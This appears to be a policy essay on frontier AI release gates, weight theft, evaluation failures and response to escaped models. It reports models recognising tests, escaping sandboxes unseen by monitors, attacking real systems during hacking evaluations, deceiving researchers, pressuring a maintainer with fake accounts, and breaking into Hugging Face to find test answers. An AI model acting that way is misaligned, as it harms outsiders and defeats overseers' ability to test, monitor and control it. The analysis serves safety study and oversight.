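They also disagreed about the benefits. Some believed that SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, a developer can't safely keep a model that would be catastrophic in such a state's hands, and the only reliable protection is not to train it. That would be an extreme conclusion to draw from a disputed opinion, but it shows why a developer should decide before training a model which attackers it must be able to stop.

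A stronger objection to paying for all this is that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a thief would gain only a few months before anyone could download a similar model. RAND accepts this argument in the extreme case, and sees no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public.

But a thief can do great damage in a few months. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous before defenders have used similar models to find and fix the same flaws. A thief could also use stolen weights to train other models, which would shorten the lag that made the theft seem unimportant. And even if the general lag is a few months, some dangerous abilities may become public later than that, or not at all, because open-weight developers may filter their training data or hold back their most dangerous models.

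The objection is more useful for deciding when security matters most. If an equivalent open model will appear in six months, a theft on the first day gives the thief a six-month advantage, and a theft five months later gives only one month. A developer should therefore protect the weights most strongly during training and the first months of use, even if the only users are its own staff. It can relax the protection once tests show that people can download a model with the same dangerous abilities.

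## How the checks fail

A developer checks every new model before release. Even a good check occasionally lets a dangerous model through, and over enough releases at least one such mistake becomes likely.

### Small miss rates add up

Suppose each release has a 1% chance of being a dangerous model that passed its tests. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that n releases include at least one such model is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 9.6% for 10 releases and 39.5% for 50. Five companies would reach 50 releases with ten models each.

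Mistakes are independent if a mistake on one model doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. This is doubtful if a developer uses the same tests every time. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the tests share a blind spot, which would let a dangerous model through in one release out of ten, and that otherwise they miss nothing. The average chance of a mistake is still 1% per release. The chance of at least one mistake in 50 releases falls to about 10%, but if the blind spot exists, the developer should expect five dangerous releases. It could withdraw those models only if it was hosting them.

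Several checks on the same model give less protection when they share a blind spot. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous models would together miss 1% if they failed independently, but 10% if they always failed on the same models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes one possible shared cause, which is that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 and OpenAI used GPT 5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that were testing those models. A reviewer should ask what would make each check fail and which other checks would fail with it.

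A 1% miss rate is also hard to verify. If a developer tests 20 models that it has deliberately made dangerous and catches them all, it can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 14%. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would have to test 299 such models and catch every one. The rate may also rise as models improve. If it is 1% for the first 25 releases and 2% for the next 25, the chance of at least one mistake is 53%.

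### When a model recognises the test

One reason to expect the miss rate to rise is that models are getting better at recognising tests. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that models were recognising tests more often and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published more evidence in December. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended), according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

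The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it suspected a test. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and may act the same way whatever it believes. The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it might suspect a test during real work too.

But the test provides little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, since that was true of only 4% of the runs. This could hide a serious problem. If a model misbehaved in 10% of the runs in which it didn't suspect a test and in none of the others, testers would see about four bad runs in 1,000, or 0.4%, while users whose requests never made it suspicious would see a rate of 10%.

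Anthropic has come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal signals, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices. This awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair because a reviewer needs that estimate to decide how far to discount a good result.

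A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, often attacked people in a simulated test after reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model's knowledge that it is being tested is still a good reason to doubt a favourable result.

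It is a warning sign when a developer publishes how often a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't compare its behaviour with and without that suspicion. The developer should report that comparison, and whether the model can tell tests from deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) studied both the tendency and the ability of four models to make this distinction.

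Developers can monitor a hosted model for problems their tests missed, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening too. In one experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted area of a computer, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all runs. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

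Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down, which creates a different problem for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

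### Old weights and new methods

A correct test result can become out of date. The weights of a published model stay the same, but people find better ways to train it further, connect it to tools or let it work for longer on each problem. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from such methods, applied after a model's initial training.

Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed published techniques and worked out how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much, and some to more than twenty. Any further training a technique needed typically used less than 1% as much computing power as the original training.

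These figures are old, and they come from benchmarks chosen to show each technique at its best. They also don't measure what happened to one set of weights over several years. But they are good evidence that a model can improve a lot after release at a cost many outsiders could afford.

A developer could measure the effect more directly by using today's methods to retest a model it tested two years ago. If the score rises by 12 points, a new model that passes by 3 points has little margin. The next two years may bring a larger or smaller gain, so the result is only a guide.

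A reviewer should be suspicious of an approval that allows for errors in today's measurement but not for later improvements. The developer can retest a hosted model every few months, but it must allow for all the later improvements before publishing a model's weights.

### Harm during testing

Tests of hacking ability ask a model to break into computers, so a badly prepared test can hurt outsiders before anyone has decided whether to release the model. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic had found by the end of July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

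In all four incidents, the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. One outside company had built all four tests.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
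| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
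| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. They could change their passwords, but nobody can undo the data exposure. No release gate could have prevented the harm, because it happened during the testing that comes before the gate.

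Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After further study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had acted recklessly. Its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

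When Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents created.

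The Mythos 5 incident also shows how one fault can defeat two checks. Anthropic ran the record of the incident through a monitor that reviews its models' work afterwards, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

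AISI had a similar incident in July, after deliberately switching on internet access. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm, and AISI has since improved its security and monitoring.

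A reviewer can look for three signs that a test is unsafe: nobody has tried to reach the internet from the test machine, and the developer is relying on a sentence in the model's instructions; nobody watches the logs while the test runs; or the model has no way to stop a task it can't complete. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

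### The most optimistic developer

A company can run its own gate perfectly and still be unable to stop a rival from publishing a similar model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of situation, in which several well-meaning parties can each take a step that affects everyone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its value. The step happens if even one of them favours it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic party, who has probably overestimated the step's value.

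Suppose the true value to society of publishing a certain kind of model is −1, meaning it would do harm. Each developer estimates this value with a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer has about a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

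To bring the combined chance back to 16%, each of the five developers could publish only if its estimate was above about 0.8. This would also stop some beneficial releases. The developers could do better by sharing their evidence and deciding together. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg discuss this among other remedies, and also suggest that a party sometimes defer to the group's judgment over its own.

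The calculation exaggerates the problem if all five developers rely on the same tests, because their errors will then be similar. It also assumes that they all want what is best for society, but a developer that expects to profit from publishing may do so even if it has made no error.

A company can create the opposite problem by giving too many people a veto. If five reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, at least one will reject it 41% of the time. This is a reason to name one person who can stop a release, or to have several reviewers discuss their evidence before any of them decides.

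If a developer is preparing to publish a model when others with similar models have decided not to, that is a sign of the unilateralist's curse. The others may be mistaken or protecting their sales, but the developer should find out their reasons before publishing.

### Who can say no

A leading company will sometimes stop its own release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October and "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

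The decision to cancel the launch was probably expensive, because OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it could have decided the other way. Cancelling a launch also doesn't remove the risk that the weights could be stolen, since they still exist unless the company deletes them.

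A company can also overrule a gate without appearing to, by changing or reinterpreting the standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. An update may be an improvement, so a reviewer should ask whether the company made it before or after seeing the results it affects.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach the next biology threshold but asks what score would have. Mowshowitz disputes the company's similar decision about research automation, citing METR's estimate that AI has made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Neither side can easily show the other is wrong without a number fixed in advance.

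Outside reviewers can make such decisions more credible, but they usually work on terms that the developer has accepted. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release and was not paid. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but readers may never learn of a review that a company has vetoed.

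A developer can also withhold a model from a reviewer. Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time AISI had missed one of the company's models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI did test Mythos 5.2. Even willing reviewers may lack the time or money to do the job well. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing power.

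Two plans would give outsiders a larger role in oversight. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

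| Arrangement | Who can say no | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The decision and the general reasons for it |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company, since a voluntary accord gives auditors no legal power to stop it | Whatever the company shows the auditors, and whatever they may publish |
| Amodei's proposal, if it became law | The government, for risky training | What the evaluators inside the company find, if they may report it |

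The auditors could discover that a company had ignored its own thresholds, but others could act on that finding only if the auditors had the right to publish it. Amodei's waiting period would cover a company's use of a new model in its own research, which release gates leave out. It would also bind every leading developer in the country, which would reduce the unilateralist's curse there but not abroad. Its value would depend on what the evaluators could test in those 60 to 90 days and whether a bad result could extend the wait.

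## What response can still do after an irreversible failure

If a dangerous model gets past every check, its weights may reach people the developer can't stop. The developer can't then regain control of the model, but other people can still limit the damage. How much they can do depends largely on what they prepared beforehand.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it. Resilience means coping with a danger once it has appeared, and learning from it. Money spent on preventing one predicted danger is wasted if a different one arrives, while hospitals, savings and technical knowledge help with almost any danger. Wildavsky therefore preferred anticipation mainly where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

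People often can't predict how an AI system will fail. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o, for example, didn't measure sycophancy, which turned out to be the problem. But some preparations help even when nobody predicted the failure. A hospital with good backups can recover its records after an attack whether the attacker used a stolen model, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applies similar reasoning to hacking. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing the systems criminals attack. Uren cites a fairly unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two hosted models. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged a single violation of its usage policy and the other flagged nine. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber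 policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software with AI before releasing it.

Wildavsky's argument for resilience works well for ordinary hacking, because most companies survive a break-in and others can learn from it. But resilience requires that the first failure leave somebody with the means to respond and a chance to do better next time. An engineered pandemic might leave neither. The argument seems most relevant to dangers people know very little about, but it is also hardest to rely on there, because they can't be confident that they would survive the first occurrence.

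Someone also has to pay for resilience in advance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers neglect resilience because its benefits are spread across society while its costs fall on whoever prepares. Mengesha wants much more planning for failure but accepts that prevention is still the better investment against existential risks.

### The preparation window

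The developer of a closed model with a dangerous new ability can give defenders access to the model before anyone else. This starts a preparation window, which lasts until attackers can get a similar model without effective safeguards. Theft of the model could end the window at any time. Otherwise, the lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough estimate of the window's length.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates this lag for hacking using two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other was a set of simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack on the main network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about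 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Matched closed models released 4 months earlier | Matched a closed model released 5 months earlier |
| Simulated network | Got as far as a closed model released just under 7 months earlier | Did worse than a weaker closed model released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of one long network attempt | About $46 | About $1.19 |

AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. The same network attempt cost about $85 with either of the closed models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which would pay for roughly 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model.

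Because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, these results don't show how often a real attack would succeed. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, independently judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, which supports the four-month figure.

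In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months in hacking ability. Barry based this estimate on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The higher figure doesn't show that the lag has grown, because Epoch AI used its own index of hacking ability. For AI abilities in general, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months since January 2026.

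The window between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of an open-weight model with similar hacking ability was shorter than Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026), and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, less than five months later. In one comparison of 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 built 50 working exploits and Mythos Preview built 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai's staged release added about two weeks to the window (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

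A defender planning for the next model should therefore probably count on about four months and treat anything more as luck.

### Whether defenders use the time

Anthropic used the time it had to run Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview without putting it on general sale. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

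Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made good use of its access. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla says in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders now "have a chance to win, decisively".

Most software doesn't have a security team like Mozilla's, and the Glasswing total counts the flaws that defenders found rather than the ones they fixed. In late April, Chmura expected attackers to exploit a growing number of known but unfixed flaws in widely used software over the following months.

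Defenders don't have to fix every known flaw, because attackers use only a small share of them. But nobody knows in advance which ones attackers will choose, and the number of flaws found is poor evidence that defenders can repair most of them within a few months.

Even a quick repair can leave users exposed for a time. Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before the update reaches Firefox users, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each of six Firefox versions came out, and the model built a working attack on all six. Each attack took less than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on the project. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed at about the same total cost. The attacks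 on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it.

Old industrial equipment is at the other extreme. A commentator in SecureWorld's *Alert* points out that owners of security cameras, door controls and heating systems often don't know what they have and rarely update it. A window of four months, or even seven, helps them very little.

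There is still little evidence from actual attacks. Blanco, citing Nathan Lambert, who favours open models, reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a report that emergency responders were under strain and thinks this "seems like the system working". That is partly convincing, since responders were evidently acting on the flaws, but overstretched responders have little capacity left for a worse month.

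In biology, attackers may get a similar window, while defenders need far longer to respond. SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well as hacking, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Regulators authorised the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, a record. Governments have since backed a goal of 100 days, but even then factories would have to make the doses and clinics give them.

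Defenders in biology also don't know what to prepare for. When a model finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla knows what to fix, but nobody can vaccinate a population against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Defenders can use the few months they have for general protection, such as better air filters, stocks of masks and checks on DNA orders. These measures would slow an outbreak, and the DNA checks might prevent one, but a few months is very little time to install new ventilation in a country's hospitals and schools.

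### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented response to an AI-driven attack so far followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test and got into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the test's answers. The dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5–7 | OpenAI finds that models have taken over an internal software service, takes it offline, adds restrictions and resumes testing |
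| 8 | Models find another flaw in the same software and reach the internet |
| 11–13 | Models break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects it to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

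Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack days before the developer noticed it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the route the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords and access keys. It checked its published software and found it clean, and it found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets on its site. An altered copy of a popular model could have spread to thousands of users.

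The models had downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data, and Hugging Face couldn't make that information secret again. The company was at least lucky that the firm whose models broke in came forward, cooperated and could say what they had taken, which a criminal would not have done.

When hosted models blocked its analysis, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The model helped the team reconstruct the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, though the company makes money from open models and so has some interest in reporting that one worked well.

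OpenAI still had sole control of the weights. It says it deactivated and encrypted the experimental model that was mainly responsible, and restricted researchers' access to it. It also reported the software flaw to the vendor, warned the owners of other services the models had used, and gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence. If a thief had been running the same model elsewhere, OpenAI could have taken all of these steps except switching the model off. Hugging Face's repairs would have worked equally well, but the attacker could have tried again the next day, against Hugging Face or anyone else.

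### A response plan for escaped weights

Published emergency plans for AI give more detail on prevention than on what follows a failure. China's emergency law divides emergency work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and a Chinese standards committee has applied the same four phases to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers' safety policies could fit into prevention and early warning, and compares its subject to fire-resistant buildings more than to fire escapes.

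Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of possible disasters, and that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file plans for them in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority could compare the plans and find, for example, that three companies were relying on the same small team of investigators.

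Heron, the hypothetical model that could help a beginner with a pathogen, is useful for testing what such a plan should contain. Suppose its developer learns that someone has copied the weights.

The developer first needs to know whom to notify. Zhang and colleagues list several legal deadlines for telling governments. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) suggests that Congress could create a national reporting system.

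Those deadlines are too long to serve as a plan. The break-in at Hugging Face took about three days, so a developer that used all five days would report such an attack after it was over. Heron's developer should call the government's security and health agencies on Tuesday, even if it isn't yet certain what the thief has. It should also have contacts at other AI companies, which may be the thief's next targets, and at companies that make DNA to order.

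Health agencies need to know which stages of making a pathogen Heron can help with, how well it did in tests with its refusals removed, and what it still gets wrong. DNA companies need to know which orders to examine more closely. Neither needs the instructions Heron produces, and publishing them would increase the danger.

The same problem arises with software, where a published fix can show attackers what to attack. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the fixes themselves private until they are ready to install. If a stolen model is good at hacking, its developer should therefore warn the maintainers of vulnerable software privately, give them access to the model, and tell the public about particular flaws once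 updates are available.

The developer should ask Hugging Face, GitHub and the large cloud companies to remove any copies of Heron and refuse to run them, and should agree with them beforehand how to identify the file. Removing copies would probably achieve less than police operations against criminal networks do, since those networks need working servers, while a copy of Heron can sit on a disconnected hard drive until the search is over. Uren describes several malicious software services that came back three to six months after police had disrupted them. Police sometimes had to act against the same service twice, but the criminals lost time and trust with each disruption.

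Physical chokepoints are more promising because they don't depend on finding the stolen copy. Someone with Heron's advice still needs biological materials and equipment. If every DNA company checks its orders, that protects people against Heron, the next model and someone who learned from a textbook. Owners of old industrial equipment that nobody will update can disconnect it from the internet and make sure staff can operate it by hand. Most of this takes months or years, so a plan that begins on the day of the theft can only speed up work already under way.

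The plan also has to provide for victims. The developer should set money aside beforehand and name someone outside the company to handle claims, so that people can get help with rent or medical bills before the lawsuits end. Victims would have great difficulty proving which model was used against them. Hugging Face couldn't tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and the victim of an attack using stolen weights would have no developer's logs to rely on. Almost nobody would be paid if claimants had to prove that the attacker used Heron, but the fund would soon run out if it covered every suspicious outbreak. The developer could agree with the government in advance on who decides claims and how strong the evidence must be.

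Mengesha would also give developers a financial reason to act by requiring them to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

### The share of harm that response must prevent

A developer might argue that response is now good enough to justify publishing a model without waiting for more tests. In the earlier release example, publishing now was worth 4.95 units and waiting for a perfect test was worth 7.96. The difference came from 5 units of expected harm. If response prevents a share r of that harm, publishing now is worth

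9.95 − 5(1 − r).

This is more than 7.96 only if r is above about 60%. If the test misses a fifth of dangerous models, response also reduces the harm from the missed models, and the required r falls to about 50%. But waiting gives defenders time to prepare, which would make response more effective after the wait than before it and raise the required r again.

The required share rises quickly with the size of the possible harm:

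| Harm if the model is dangerous | Share that response must prevent |
|---|---|
| $40 billion | Almost none |
| $100 billion (the original example) | 60% |
| $200 billion | 80% |
| $1 trillion | 96% |
| $100 trillion | 99.96% |

No public health system could credibly promise the last figure for an engineered pandemic. The argument from response is therefore worth considering mainly for large but limited harms, such as a wave of hacking.

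Even 60% is hard to reach, because response has to protect most of the targets before most of the harm happens. Suppose the harm would fall evenly across all vulnerable companies. If 80% of them install a fix, and a quarter of the harm happens before they do, response prevents 80% × 75%, or 60%, of the harm. If half the harm happens first, it prevents only 40%. Both figures would be lower if attackers moved on to the companies that hadn't installed the fix.

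The developer also has to avoid counting the same response twice. An estimate of $100 billion in harm may already reflect the usual work of police, hospitals and software companies. In that case, r should include only what they would do beyond that.

Repair records are the most obvious evidence for a figure like 60%. The developer could host the model for several months, give defenders early access, and measure how many of the flaws they fix and how many users install the fixes. It should weight each flaw by the damage it could cause, since fixing 20 flaws in widely used software may prevent more harm than fixing 2,000 in rarely used programs. The total of more than 10,000 flaws found under Glasswing can't support a figure of 60% because it doesn't show how many were fixed. Firefox's repairs are better evidence, but GLM-5.3 still got into all six versions the researchers tested.

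Exercises could supply the other half of the evidence. One team would use the model to attack a realistic network while another team defended it, and the developer would compare the damage with what the same attack does to an undefended network. AISI's simulated networks can't yet provide this comparison because they have no active defenders. The defending team should also be typical of the organisations at risk, because a result from Mozilla's engineers is weak evidence of how a small hospital with one IT technician would fare.

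A developer without such measurements should assume that response prevents little of the harm. If it prevents 20%, publishing now is worth 5.95 units, still about 2 less than waiting for the test.
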